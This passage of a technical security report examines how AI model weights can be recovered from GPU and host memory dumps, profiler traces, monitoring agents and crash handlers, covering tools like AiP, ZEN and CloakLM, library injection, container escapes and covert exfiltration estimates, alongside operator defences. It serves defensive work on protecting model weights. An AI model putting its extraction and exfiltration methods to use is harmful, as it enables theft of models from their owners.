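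In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) built AiP, a tool for accident investigators. In their example, a self-driving car misreads a traffic sign and crashes. The car's model has kept training since its release, so no stored copy matches it. An investigator who suspects a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, needs the version that was running. In a simulation of this case, a test that examines a model's weights found the backdoor in every poisoned model that AiP had rebuilt, while a test that could only send the model inputs and look at its answers found none.

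### Why AiP needs two images

Device memory holds long runs of numbers without labels. The first layer of MobileNetV1, an image-recognition model, has 864 weights arranged as 3 × 3 × 3 × 32. In memory they are 864 consecutive numbers, and the next layer's numbers may follow directly. The same numbers could also be read as a 27 × 32 table or as part of a longer array.

Host memory holds the missing description. PyTorch and TensorFlow, a similar framework from Google, keep a record of each tensor there, with its name, shape, number type and pointer (the address where its data begin). In outline, AiP works from these records to the numbers:

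1. It finds the model's process in the host image, and within it the object that represents the model.
2. It lists the model's layers with their names and shapes.
3. It searches for tensor records that match, and discards leftovers that the program had already released.
4. It follows each remaining pointer into the GPU image and reads as many numbers as the shape requires.
5. It puts the numbers into an empty model of the same structure on another computer.

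AiP found three possible pointers for MobileNetV1's first layer and ruled out two because they did not lead to valid regions of device memory.

The host image covered all of the server's physical memory. Immediately afterwards, the researchers made the GPU image by writing to the named pipe that triggers a GPU core dump. Recovery succeeded even though the programs were production versions without debugging information and the operating system placed data at random addresses, a standard defence against intruders.

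A single crash can leave both the GPU and host memory contents needed to rebuild a model on disk, because the abort that follows a GPU core dump can also produce a host core dump. AiP is designed for an image of the whole host memory, so it would need some adaptation to work with a core dump, but the tensor records are in the memory of the model's own process, which a host core dump preserves. Operators who keep both files can make rebuilding harder by storing them separately under different access rules.

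### AiP's results

The researchers tested four image-recognition models and one that judges whether film reviews are positive. They ran each model in three versions of PyTorch and three of TensorFlow, for a total of 30 cases. All the models ran on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card with 11 GB of memory.

| | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 1.6, 1.10 and 1.11 | 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 |
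| Weights per model | 0.9 to 60.3 million | 2.8 to 94.6 million |
| Share of weights recovered | 100% | 100% |
| Change in accuracy after rebuilding | None | None |
| Invalid tensor records discarded per model | 0 | 8 to 849 |
| Recovery time | 74 to 648 seconds | 1,046 to 21,307 seconds |

The slowest recovery took almost six hours. TensorFlow links a model to its tensors less directly than PyTorch does, so AiP had more records to search. The number of weights mattered much less. In TensorFlow 2.3, AiP needed 9,551 seconds for an image model with 94.6 million weights and 9,781 seconds for the film-review model, which has 2.8 million.

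In their instructions for repeating the tests, Oygenblik and colleagues estimate that each main experiment takes six days of human work, two days of computing and 2 TB of storage, including training the models and collecting the images. A thief with one dump would have less to do if AiP already supported the model's software.

### Recovering the code as well

Weights only work with code that runs each layer's calculation correctly. For standard layers, anyone can get that code from a public framework. Custom layers are harder to rebuild because AiP does not recover their code.

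A successor called ZEN fills this gap. *Achieving Zen*, by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, explains that a Python program keeps its compiled code in host memory while it runs, even if its files are encrypted on disk. ZEN collects this code and picks out the functions that belong to the model. In a test on a drone's vision model, it found 59,054 functions in memory and narrowed them down to 342. ZEN then looks for the closest match in a library of public models and patches that model's code to match the recovered version.

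The researchers presented ZEN in February 2026 after testing it on seven public base models and 14 modified versions. ZEN identified the right base model every time, and all 21 rebuilt models ran with the same or nearly the same performance as the originals. By comparison, exporting only the weights and structure to ONNX, a standard file format for models, worked for just one of the 14 modified versions.

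The largest model in the test was Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, about 85 times as many as AiP's largest. But the paper describes only an image of host memory. At two bytes each, the weights take up 16 GB, so the test server's 64 GB of host memory could have held a full copy. The result therefore doesn't show that ZEN can recover this many weights from GPU memory. The researchers also checked the Llama models less strictly than the others, running 100 text samples and judging by hand whether the output was reasonable.

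ZEN shows with more certainty that code in a host memory dump can reveal a model's private design, even if the dump contains no weights. Leaving device memory out of GPU dumps therefore does not make the host dump harmless.

### What changes with a frontier model

A bigger model does not make AiP's search much harder, because AiP looks up whole tensors and bigger models have more numbers in each tensor. The trillion-parameter model from the background section has about 10,000 times as many weights as AiP's largest, so its files would be larger. AiP followed 940 GPU pointers for its largest model, whereas the version of Llama 3 in ZEN's test has only 291 tensors.

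Much of a dump may not be weights. While a language model answers a request, it keeps intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache. *PackKV* (2025) gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model working on a 100,000-token text, which needs 50 GB for the cache and 14 GB for the weights. Someone with the host image can follow the model's pointers to the weights and ignore the cache, but otherwise they have to search the whole dump or send all of it out.

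AiP's tests used one GPU. A model split over eight GPUs produces eight GPU images, and the tensor records for each describe only its own shard. To join the shards, the thief has to know how the program divided each layer. For public serving software such as vLLM, the rule is in the source code. For private software, it is in the running program's code, which is also in host memory. If the GPUs are in several servers, the thief needs a host image from each one.

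To save memory, many serving programs store weights in eight or four bits. They may pack two four-bit weights into one byte and keep separate scale factors for converting them back. AiP reads weights as plain floating-point numbers and passes them through NumPy, a Python library that has no standard four-bit type, so it would need an extra unpacking step for each compressed format. The scale factors and conversion code are also in memory, because the running model needs them, but neither AiP's tests nor ZEN's cover compressed weights.

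**Private frameworks.** AiP recognises the internal records of PyTorch and TensorFlow, and each additional version of these frameworks required three to five new definitions. ZEN would need further engineering for models that run in compiled C++ programs. For an unfamiliar framework, an investigator would first have to work out how it lays out its data. A private framework therefore protects best against outsiders, because an employee who can read its source code can look up the layout. Employees are also the people most likely to have access to dumps.

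AiP was also tested, on a small scale, on models whose weights were changing. The researchers trained two image models continuously and took ten snapshots of each, five minutes apart. Partway through, they fed in poisoned data, and the backdoor's success rate jumped from almost zero to about 98% in one model and 100% in the other. The rebuilt models matched the running ones at every snapshot, including after the jump, so the recovered weights were the ones in use when each snapshot was taken.

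On a cluster, dumps of different GPUs may start at slightly different times, so the combined weights may come from neighbouring training steps. The mismatch should be small, because pausing one GPU soon stalls the others and a single step changes the weights very little. A model rebuilt from these mixed weights would probably still work, but AiP's test used only one GPU, so it can't confirm this.

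cuda-checkpoint and CRIU can together save a checkpoint of a whole running job, from which the model needs no rebuilding. Someone who obtained such a checkpoint could restart the program on compatible hardware and software without knowing how its framework stores tensors. *CRIUgpu* (2025) reports tests of such a system on A100 and H100 GPUs with models up to Llama 3.1 8B. GPU memory made up more than 80% of each checkpoint, so the saved state definitely included device memory, which is not certain for ZEN's Llama test.

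### Rebuilding without the host image

An attacker may be able to reach device memory but not host memory, for example through a modified driver on a neighbouring machine. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, tested what such an attacker could do with a dump from vLLM. They assumed the attacker knows the model's architecture and has one input with its correct output.

By default, PyTorch and vLLM place weights in long unbroken stretches of device memory. The researchers divided the dump into these stretches and tried them in different orders until the model gave the known output. They could rebuild models of up to 11 GB in about eight hours, and the largest was a stack of 16 Llama layers.

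Trying every order works only if there are few pieces. Ten pieces can go in 3.6 million orders, and twenty in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The 1 TB example model is about 90 times larger than 11 GB and is split into shards, so trying orders blindly is unlikely to work on it. An attacker could do better by comparing the weights' averages and spreads, which tend to differ between layers.

In a separate attack, researchers broke the isolation between two programs on the same GPU, so that one could read the other's memory. They copied about 16 GB of weights in around 1.5 minutes, then spent another 15 minutes comparing statistics to identify which of four public model families the weights belonged to. They did not rebuild the model. But for a modified version of a public model, the family largely reveals the architecture, which Jain and colleagues' attacker has to know from the start.

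### Scrambling the weights in device memory

CloakLM is a defence against attackers who see only raw memory or the traffic between the host and the GPU. Jain and colleagues designed it for companies that run their models on rented GPUs in someone else's data centre. It adds about 300 lines of code to PyTorch and vLLM.

A program refers to device memory by virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical locations in 2 MB blocks called pages. CloakLM scatters the pages at random across physical memory and updates the translation to match. The program still finds every tensor at the expected virtual address, but someone who copies the physical memory gets the pages out of order. CloakLM also loads the layers in random order and fills the connection between host and GPU with dummy traffic, which slows copying.

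For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of address ranges with unbroken physical storage fell from 91% to 2.4%. This makes blind rebuilding far harder, because even a 64 MB model occupies 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders.

| Measurement | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model rebuilt from device memory in about 8 hours | 11 GB | About 64 MB at most |
| Time to copy 48 GB out over the host connection | About 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |
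| Accuracy of a small two-way classifier rebuilt from intercepted traffic | About 90% | About 50%, no better than guessing |
| Extra start-up time from dummy traffic | None | 9.1 seconds for 8 billion parameters, 35.5 seconds for 30 billion |
| Time for one shuffle of the pages | None | 1.6 to 3 seconds |

The researchers simulated the intercepted traffic from software records because real interception requires special hardware. They measured no slowdown in the individual steps of generating text. Overall performance also stayed stable when CloakLM reshuffled the pages every 1,500 steps, but more frequent shuffling slowed the service. Repeated shuffling is meant for an attacker who keeps watching; one shuffle at start-up is enough against a single dump.

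CloakLM's overhead is low, but the tests leave the strength of its protection uncertain. Jain and colleagues aim to make rebuilding a model cost more than training an equivalent one. Their memory test shows only that trying different page orders did not succeed within eight hours. It does not cover an attacker who sorts pages by their statistics. If the target is a modified version of a public model, the attacker could also compare each page with the public weights. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that determined attackers may eventually get around CloakLM.

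They leave training to future work, partly because weights copied during training soon go out of date. That offers little protection near the end of a training run, when a snapshot may be almost as good as the finished model.

CloakLM does not protect against the debugging tools in the previous two sections. It assumes that the host's operating system and drivers are trustworthy, and its threat model excludes attackers who can read the address translation table. CUDA-GDB and GPU core dumps read memory through the program's own virtual addresses, so each tensor appears in its normal order. Randomizing the order of the layers doesn't help either, because the records in host memory still point to each layer. AiP's method should therefore work on a server that runs CloakLM. The driver flag that leaves global memory out of core dumps gives an operator more protection against them.

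## Nsight, the PyTorch profiler and monitoring agents

Profilers and monitoring agents measure how fast and how reliably a job runs. The files they write, such as profiler traces of operations and timings, almost always contain only metadata, but the programs themselves can access much more. A profiler's library usually runs inside the model's own process, and a monitoring agent, which runs permanently and reports on a server's health, often has administrator rights. An operator therefore has to assess the software separately from its output.

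### What the profilers record

NVIDIA has two main profilers for CUDA programs. Nsight Systems draws a timeline of a whole program, including its GPU functions and its copies between host and device memory. Nsight Compute examines one GPU function at a time and reports figures such as how busy the arithmetic units were. PyTorch has its own profiler, which labels the work with the names of the model's operations. A separate PyTorch tool takes memory snapshots, which list what the program has allocated on the GPU.

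A trace records very little about the loading of weights onto a GPU. NVIDIA's *CUpti_ActivityMemcpy6* defines the record of a memory copy in CUPTI, a library that many CUDA profilers rely on. Nsight Systems can export similar records to a database, and NVIDIA's *SQLite Export Schema Reference* lists the columns. The entry below follows that layout, with invented values for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of weights at two bytes each.

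| Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1,204,511,000 | Start time in nanoseconds |
| end | 1,205,182,000 | End time in nanoseconds |
| deviceId | 0 | The GPU involved |
| streamId | 7 | The queue of GPU work that included the copy |
| bytes | 33,554,432 | Amount of data copied |
| copyKind | 1 | From host memory to device memory |

The copy moved about 34 MB of weights, but the entry contains none of them. Summaries contain even less detail. A sample report in Purdue RCAC's *nvidia nsight systems*, a guide for users of a university computing centre, records 324 copies to the GPU and 160 back, along with their sizes and durations.

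PyTorch's memory snapshots also have no field for stored values. *Understanding CUDA Memory Usage* (2023) sets out their full structure: addresses, sizes, whether each block is in use, and the lines of code that requested it. According to PyTorch's *torch.profiler* (2020), the profiler can record memory allocations, source lines, hardware counters and the shapes of each operation's inputs. While recording shapes, it temporarily holds references to the tensors, which can keep them in memory longer, but it does not write their contents to the trace.

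| Tool | What its normal output contains | Memory contents? |
|---|---|---|
| Nsight Systems | Timeline of function calls, GPU functions, memory copies and CPU activity | No |
| Nsight Compute | Performance figures, launch settings and compiled code of GPU functions | No, but the tool may copy memory while measuring |
| PyTorch profiler | Operation names and timings; optionally shapes, allocations and source lines | No, but an optional execution trace can save some tensors |
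| PyTorch memory snapshot | Addresses, sizes, allocation history and source lines | No |

This metadata could still help someone who has a GPU core dump from the same run. AiP, the tool that rebuilds models from memory images, takes each tensor's address and shape from host memory. A snapshot supplies addresses and sizes, and a PyTorch trace can supply shapes. Together they would make a partial map of the dump, so operators should store traces and core dumps under different access rules.

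Some fields also hold whatever text the program puts there. PyTorch's profiler lets a program add its own metadata to a trace, and snapshots can include notes attached to individual allocations. The file format doesn't guarantee that these fields are harmless. An operator who wants that guarantee can limit exports to a fixed list of numeric fields.

File size is a poor warning sign of copied weights. Each entry in a snapshot's history takes several kilobytes, and files from long runs can easily reach gigabytes, according to PyTorch. A shard of a small model could be about as large, so an alarm based only on size would either miss it or go off during normal profiling.

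### Where engineers send the reports

Engineers often read a report on a different machine from the one that produced it. NVIDIA's Nsight Systems *User Guide* says they can copy the collected data to any system. The tool can also run a command of the engineer's choice as soon as a report is ready, and that command could upload the report.

According to NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute* manual, when an engineer profiles a program on a remote server, the tool copies its command-line profiler to the server over SSH (an encrypted login connection), runs the program there and copies the report back to the engineer's computer. To permit this, an operator has to let files travel from the server to a workstation.

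PyTorch's snapshot viewer is a web page that runs in the engineer's browser and does not upload the file. AI agents may send profiling data elsewhere. In 2026, NVIDIA expanded the Nsight Systems command line for both people and AI agents, according to its *Get Started With Nsight Systems*. One new command runs database queries on a report. If the agent uses another company's model, the query results go to that company, including any function names that reveal an unreleased design.

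### Nsight Compute's temporary copies of memory

Nsight Compute copies memory contents because a GPU can count only a few kinds of event at once. To collect more, the tool runs the same GPU function several times and counts different events in each pass. NVIDIA calls this kernel replay, a kernel being a GPU function. Many functions overwrite their own inputs, so the tool has to put the original data back between passes. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* gives the steps:

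1. For the first pass, Nsight Compute saves all the GPU memory that the function can access.
2. After that pass, it works out which parts the function changed.
3. Before each later pass, it restores those parts.

When Nsight Compute copies data from GPU memory, it stores the copy in free device memory if there is enough, and otherwise in host memory. It makes no copy if it can collect the requested metrics in one pass. Its report does not include the copied data.

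Serving software usually leaves too little free device memory for this. On one of the 192 GB GPUs from the core dump example, profiling a single function could copy up to 192 GB into host memory. Anyone who can read the process's host memory could then read the weights without a GPU debugger. A host core dump taken at that moment could also include the weights, even if the operator has turned off GPU core dumps.

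Other profilers can also make such copies. eunomia-dev's *CUPTI Checkpoint API Tutorial* shows how a program can use CUPTI to save and restore GPU state between runs of a function.

Engineers can avoid the copy by choosing application replay, in which Nsight Compute reruns the whole program for each pass. This takes longer because a model server has to reload its weights each time. It also requires the program to do the same GPU work in the same order on every run.

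A copy of the model with random weights on a separate machine, as used for debugging, often works for profiling too. The speed of most GPU functions depends much more on the shapes of the tensors than on the numbers in them. An exception is a mixture-of-experts model, in which the weights determine which parts of the model process each token. Random weights may spread the work over the GPUs differently, so the measurements may not match the real model's.

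### PyTorch settings that save tensor values

A PyTorch execution trace describes a model's operations as a graph, so that engineers can replay the workload in a benchmark or simulator. Most operations can be replayed from their tensor shapes alone, with random numbers as the data. Operations that look up entries in a table by position are harder to replay, because random positions may fall outside the table or make the access pattern unrealistic.

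PyTorch therefore has an option to save extra data with an execution trace, including GPU code generated for the model and index tensors, which hold such positions. A code change on GitCode adds execution traces to Huawei's version of the PyTorch profiler. Its tests include a setting named ENABLE_PYTORCH_EXECUTION_TRACE_SAVE_INTEGRAL_TENSOR_DATA, where "integral" refers to whole numbers.

Weights are usually floating-point numbers, so this setting would normally leave them out. But some compressed models store weights as eight-bit integers, and the setting could save these if an engineer selects an operation that takes them as input. A saved index tensor may also expose what a user wrote. A language model receives its input as integers, one for each token, and anyone with the model's vocabulary, whether public or stolen, can turn them back into text.

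Engineers can turn on execution traces and the extra data through environment variables, and PyTorch then writes the trace to a temporary file and leaves it there. As with GPU core dumps, a reviewer who looks only at the model's code would miss the setting, and a cleanup script that checks only the job's own folder would not delete the file.

PyTorch's compiler, which turns a model into faster code, also writes debugging files. According to PyTorch, these can include graphs of the model at several stages, the generated code, and a script that runs the graph with dummy inputs. The files reveal the architecture in detail but need not contain the weights.

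Other compiler settings do save values. AOTInductor, which compiles a PyTorch model before deployment, has a debugging mode that writes the tensors used by each GPU function to files. PyTorch's tool for reproducing compiler failures can also store a graph's real inputs next to the reproduction script. The compiler often treats a model's weights as inputs, so both features can write weights to disk. Engineers use them when a compiled model gives wrong answers, because dummy inputs may not reproduce the fault. Operators can restrict these settings to machines with the same protection as the original weights.

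### Libraries that run inside the model's process

A profiler must record the model's requests to the GPU, and it usually does this by injecting code into the process that runs the model. According to NVIDIA, Nsight Compute starts the program and inserts its measurement libraries into the new process, where they intercept the program's communication with the CUDA driver.

If the environment variable CUDA_INJECTION64_PATH is set to the path of a library, the CUDA driver loads that library when a program starts to use CUDA. Developers of profilers and monitoring tools use this mechanism to load their tools without changing the program.

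An injected library has the same access to device memory as any other code in the process, so it can call the driver to copy out the weights. The driver cannot distinguish a profiler's request from any other. NVIDIA's libraries use this access for measurement, but another library loaded the same way could use it for any purpose.

Some measurements require changes to the model's GPU code. For example, Nsight Compute can add instructions to a function to count how often each line runs. NVIDIA notes that these line-by-line measurements need no special profiling permission when collected from the command line. Restricting access to performance counters therefore does not prevent code injection.

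The ptrace rules that limit CUDA-GDB don't prevent library injection, because the library loads when the program starts and no other process has to attach. But to inject a library into a model server that is already running, someone would normally have to restart it. NVIDIA says Nsight Compute can attach only to programs that another copy of the tool has started. Nsight Systems can trace CUDA processes across a server, but only those that the same user launched after the trace began.

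The launch settings therefore need the same review as they do for GPU core dumps, and an operator can also make the program's files read-only. Thiergart and colleagues' rule that only signed code may run near weights would also cover injected libraries, if the system checks libraries as well as programs.

### Three monitoring agents

Monitoring agents run all the time, often on every server, whereas an engineer may run a profiler for a few minutes. DCGM exporter publishes readings from Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), NVIDIA's software for managing GPU servers. Dynolog is an open-source agent from Meta. Parca Agent, from Polar Signals, uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel.

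| Agent | What it collects | Rights it needs | Where the data go |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGM exporter | Temperature, power, memory use, errors and activity of each GPU | Access to the GPUs; NVIDIA's standard container settings add SYS_ADMIN, a broad administrator right, for detailed activity figures | A web address on the server, from which a monitoring system fetches them |
| Dynolog | CPU, network, disk and GPU readings; PyTorch traces on request | Usually runs as a system service with administrator rights | Readings go to a log or monitoring system, traces to a file path chosen in the request |
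| Parca Agent | The functions that programs spend time in, and the names and timings of GPU functions | Administrator rights and a view of all processes on the server | A Parca server that the operator runs, or Polar Signals' cloud service |

The monitoring system, typically the open-source program Prometheus, connects to DCGM exporter every few seconds and collects the latest GPU metrics. On a shared cluster, the exporter can add the name of the job that uses each GPU. None of this requires reading a job's memory. Operators who don't need the detailed activity figures can remove the SYS_ADMIN right and still get temperatures, memory use and most error reports.

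Dynolog can also start PyTorch's profiler inside a running job. The job has to opt in through an environment variable and then registers with Dynolog. When an engineer sends a request over the network, Dynolog passes it to the job, and the profiler writes a trace. This makes it practical to trace a large training job without restarting it. The engineer doesn't need to log in to the server or attach a debugger, so the ptrace rules don't apply. An operator should limit which computers can reach Dynolog's network port and which folders can receive traces.

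Parca Agent uses eBPF to observe all programs on a server without changes to their code. Linux checks each eBPF program before running it, mainly to make sure it can't crash the system. An eBPF program with the right permissions can read the host memory of the processes it observes, but it can't directly read GPU memory, where the weights are.

To profile GPU work, Parca therefore needs a second component, a small library that is loaded into the CUDA program through the injection variable and uses CUPTI to record GPU functions. The eBPF program picks up the names and timings from the library. Calling the whole system an eBPF profiler can obscure that this library runs inside the model's process, with full access to the weights.

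Parca Agent also uploads debugging information from the programs it observes, unless the operator turns this off. The server needs this information to translate memory addresses into function names. The information contains no weights, but it can include function names from a company's private software.

### What a compromised update could reach

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds Orion, a program for monitoring company networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update. A compromised update to a GPU agent could spread the same way, because operators tend to install the same version on all their servers.

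What the malicious version could reach depends on how the operator runs the agent:

- **A container with GPU access only.** The driver keeps the agent out of other processes' device memory. The attacker would need a second flaw to get to the weights.
- **A container with SYS_ADMIN.** The driver's separation still applies, but several known methods of escaping from a container rely on this right. An attacker who escapes becomes an administrator of the server.
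- **Administrator rights and a view of all processes.** The agent could attach a debugger to the model, turn on core dumps for new jobs or read weights left in host memory.
- **A library inside the model's process.** The attacker could copy the weights at once, without administrator rights or any further flaw.

A small injected library may therefore need closer review than the much larger agent that collects its results, but it may get less scrutiny because people see it as an accessory.

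The attacker still has to send the weights out. Suppose an exporter publishes 50 readings for each of eight GPUs every 15 seconds, at 100 bytes per reading, or about 2.7 kilobytes a second. Hidden in a stream of this size, the 1 TB model would take almost 12 years to leave one server. If 1,000 servers run the same model and each sends a different part, it would take just over four days. On a large fleet, the operator therefore needs a cap on total monitoring traffic as well as on each server's.

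The monitoring system opens the connection to DCGM exporter, so an operator can block all outbound connections from the exporter. Parca Agent has to send its data to a server, but an operator can run that server inside the protected network. The profiles then don't go to an outside service, and the agent doesn't need internet access.

Operators can also approve each version by its cryptographic fingerprint and test updates first on servers without valuable weights. This delays updates, including security fixes. Removing the agents would be worse, since operators would lose early warning of overheating, memory errors and failing GPUs.

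### Why NVIDIA restricts performance counters

Performance counters are circuits in the GPU that count events such as memory reads and stalled instructions. NVIDIA's drivers have restricted access to administrators by default since early 2019. *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, NVIDIA's help page for engineers who run into the restriction, attributes it to a security notice about a 2018 study.

*Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that one program could use the counters to spy on another on the same GPU. The spy reads only its own counters, but the two programs compete for the GPU's memory and arithmetic units, so the victim's activity changes the spy's readings. This is a side channel, a way to infer secret information from its effects on something else.

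The neural-network test used a small training program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks. The researchers varied the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons and took ten samples at each size. For each sample, the spy ran 100 GPU functions of its own and read the counters after every one. The researchers then trained standard classifiers to work out the layer's size from these readings.

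The best classifier identified only the number of neurons in the input layer, with a precision of 88.6%. The study recovered no weights. Its introduction says that a spy can reconstruct a network's internal structure, but UC Riverside (2018), the researchers' university, described the result more modestly, as extracting structure such as the number of neurons in a layer.

The attacks on graphics programs strengthened the case for the restriction. Naghibijouybari and colleagues used the counters to identify, with 93% precision, which of 200 popular websites a user was visiting. In another attack, they inferred the timing of keystrokes in a password box from changes in the GPU's free memory.

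NVIDIA rated the flaw's severity low, at 2.2 out of 10, in a notice reproduced by Vulners. Aqua Security's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) shows that the US National Vulnerability Database rated it medium, at 5.5, on the assumption that an attack could do great harm to confidentiality. NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail* adds that an attacker needs a local user account and can't exploit the flaw over a network.

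The lower score seems more accurate for weights. The spy also has to share a GPU with the model, and a large model usually runs on GPUs that no other job uses. The restriction is more useful on a shared cluster where different customers run small jobs.

### How the restriction can backfire

Engineers who need the counters must request extra privileges. On Linux, an administrator account or the SYS_ADMIN capability is enough, and since driver version R565, so is the narrower PERFMON capability. For profiling inside a container, NVIDIA tells administrators to either enable access on the host or start the container with SYS_ADMIN.

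Granting SYS_ADMIN protects against a side channel that has revealed the size of a layer, but it gives the container a privilege that could help an intruder take over the server. Opening the counters to ordinary users may be safer on a server that runs only one company's model. NVIDIA lets administrators decide whether to "accept the security risk" and allow access for everyone.

Driver version R610 offers finer control by letting an administrator give a particular user or group one of three permissions: profiling within a program's own GPU context, profiling across the whole GPU, or hardware tracing across the whole GPU. Each permission applies to every GPU on the server that the user can already access and does not grant access to any others.

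The new permissions exist alongside an older driver setting. If the older setting allows everyone to use the counters, the new permissions have no effect. If it restricts the counters to administrators, the new permissions can still give other users access, but the driver's old status flag won't show this, so an auditor of a system running R610 or later has to check both the setting and the permissions. NVIDIA plans to remove the older setting in a future release. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode switches the counters off in hardware.

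### Flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent flaws in these tools threaten the engineer's computer more directly than the GPU's memory. NVIDIA assigned the scores below, on the same scale of 0 to 10.

| Disclosed | Software | Flaw | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | CUDA Toolkit | Nine flaws in two programs for inspecting compiled GPU code, triggered by malformed files | Low |
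| July 2025 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) | A malicious container could run code as an administrator of the host | 9.0, critical |
| January 2026 | Nsight Systems (CVE-2025-33228) | A script for analysing reports could run commands hidden in its input | 7.3, high |
| January 2026 | Nsight Systems (CVE-2025-33230) | The Linux installer could run commands hidden in the installation path | 7.3, high |

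Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found the nine flaws in the CUDA Toolkit. To exploit them, an attacker would have to get an engineer to open a harmful file, and the likely result was a crash or a small leak of the inspecting program's own memory. The January 2026 flaws in Nsight Systems are more serious because they let an attacker run commands, though an engineer still has to run the script or installer with the attacker's text.

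An engineer's workstation is still a useful target because it often holds the login keys for GPU servers, and engineers regularly open reports and compiled code from colleagues or customers. PyTorch's memory snapshots carry a related risk by design, because they use pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program loads it. Engineers should not load a stranger's snapshot in Python.

The Container Toolkit flaw gave attackers the shortest path to weights. The toolkit gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs, and many clusters depend on it. The security company Wiz found that one of its start-up programs ran with administrator rights on the host but accepted environment variables from the container. A container could use LD_PRELOAD, a Linux variable for loading extra libraries, to inject its own code into that program. The attack needed only a three-line container file. On a shared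 server, a customer could have used it to take control of the host and reach every other customer's models.

DCGM had a serious flaw in 2023. A malicious message sent to its background service through a network socket could make the service write past the end of a memory buffer. NVIDIA warned that an attacker could use this to crash the service or tamper with data. DCGM exporter can use the same service, so operators should keep the service's socket closed to other machines even if they publish the exporter's readings.

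## Host crash reports and the theft of Microsoft's signing key

When a program crashes, Linux can save its host memory to a file called a host core dump. The file normally leaves out device memory, but it can include weights held in host memory. People who never had access to the model server may get a copy of the file. In 2023, Microsoft suggested that a stolen signing key had probably leaked through a crash dump. Six months later, it acknowledged that it had not found a crash dump containing the key.

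### What Linux saves when a program crashes

Linux stops a faulty program by sending it a signal. Some signals, including those for an invalid memory access or an abort, also make the kernel (the core of the operating system) produce a core dump. A program normally aborts after a GPU core dump, so this abort can produce a host core dump too. When host memory runs out, Linux kills a program with a signal that produces no dump.

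A machine-wide setting named core_pattern controls where the dump goes. According to Linux man-pages' *core(5)* (2026), the setting can contain a file name or a command. If it contains a file name, the kernel writes the dump to that file, by default in the program's working directory. If it contains a command, the kernel starts another program, called a handler, and passes the dump to it. The handler runs with administrator rights on the host, even if the crash happened inside a container.

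Many Linux distributions come with a crash dump handler. Qualys (2025), a security company, lists Fedora, Red Hat Enterprise Linux (RHEL) 9, SUSE and Arch Linux among those that use systemd-coredump, which stores the dump for later study. Ubuntu uses Apport, which also gathers logs and package details into a report for developers.

Each process also has a filter that selects which kinds of memory the kernel saves:

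| Kind of memory | In the dump by default? |
|---|---|
| Private memory that the program requested for its data | Yes |
| Shared memory with no file behind it | Yes |
| Private huge pages (large blocks that speed up memory access) | Yes |
| Shared huge pages | No |
| Files that the program has mapped into memory | No |
| Memory-mapped I/O, through which the processor reaches devices | Never |

A program can mark a region of its memory to be left out of dumps. If developers mark the buffers that hold weights, the dump still shows which functions were running, as a GPU core dump without memory does.

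Many operators disable core dumps by setting their maximum size to zero. The kernel does not enforce this limit when it passes the dump to a handler, so the handler must enforce it. systemd-coredump does, but a company's own handler may not.

### Whether the dump includes device memory

On a server with separate GPUs, a host core dump should not contain device memory, because the processor normally cannot directly access memory allocated with cudaMalloc. The process holds the address of the weights, but only the GPU can use it. Drivers can make part of device memory visible to the processor, but they do so through memory-mapped I/O, which Linux never includes in core dumps.

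Whether a crash dump includes CUDA's managed memory or pinned memory depends on how the driver sets up the memory. Managed memory has one address that works on both the processor and the GPU, and the driver moves the data between them as needed. Pinned memory is host memory that the operating system may not move, so that the GPU can copy it quickly. An operator can find out whether a dump includes either kind by filling it with a recognisable pattern, crashing the program and searching the dump for the pattern.

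In NVIDIA's Grace Hopper systems, the processor and GPU share an address space, so the GPU can work directly on memory that a program requested in the ordinary way. The data may physically be in GPU memory, but Linux treats it as the program's private memory, so a default dump should include it. The driver still manages memory requested with cudaMalloc, which PyTorch uses by default. Running the same test on such a system would show what a dump contains.

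### When weights are in host memory

A program that loads weights by reading the file into a buffer puts them in its private memory, and a crash at that point can write them to the dump. Many programs instead map the file into memory, and the default filter leaves mapped files out of the dump unless the program has changed their contents. Programs usually release large buffers after loading, but if a program keeps a copy for quick restarts, a crash at any time while it runs can write the weights to the dump.

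The weights often pass through a pinned buffer on their way to the GPU. The buffer holds only a piece of the model at a time, so a crash dump would capture at most the latest piece.

When a model does not fit in GPU memory, a program can offload some layers to host memory and send them to the GPU when needed. vLLM also has a sleep mode that moves a model's weights to host memory so another job can use the GPU. In training, developers may offload the optimiser's data, which often includes a copy of the weights at four bytes per weight. For the one-trillion-parameter model, that copy alone takes up 4 TB across several servers.

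**Checkpointing.** To avoid holding up training, many jobs copy their weights to host memory and continue while a background task writes the checkpoint to storage. Until the task finishes, host memory contains the entire shard.

Offloading exposes the weights longest because they may stay in host memory for the whole run. Offloading and checkpointing often use pinned memory for speed, so the result of the operator's test matters most for jobs that use either.

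Engineers can also create a host core dump without a crash. GDB's gcore command saves the memory of a running process, subject to the same ptrace rules as a debugger.

### When the kernel itself crashes

A kernel crash stops the whole server, so no handler can run. Operators who want a record of the crash use kdump. They reserve some host memory for a second, smaller kernel. If the main kernel crashes, the second one starts in the reserved memory and copies the rest of the host's memory to a disk or another server.

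The standard kdump settings in RHEL and Ubuntu filter out free memory, cached files and the memory of ordinary programs. This leaves mostly the kernel's own data, so the crash dump should contain no weights. An engineer who turns the filter off to investigate a difficult fault gets an image of all host memory, like the ones researchers used to rebuild models. The image does not include the memory of separate GPUs, but on systems such as Grace Hopper, Linux can manage GPU memory much like ordinary system memory, so operators should check what kdump saves there.

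### Where the files go

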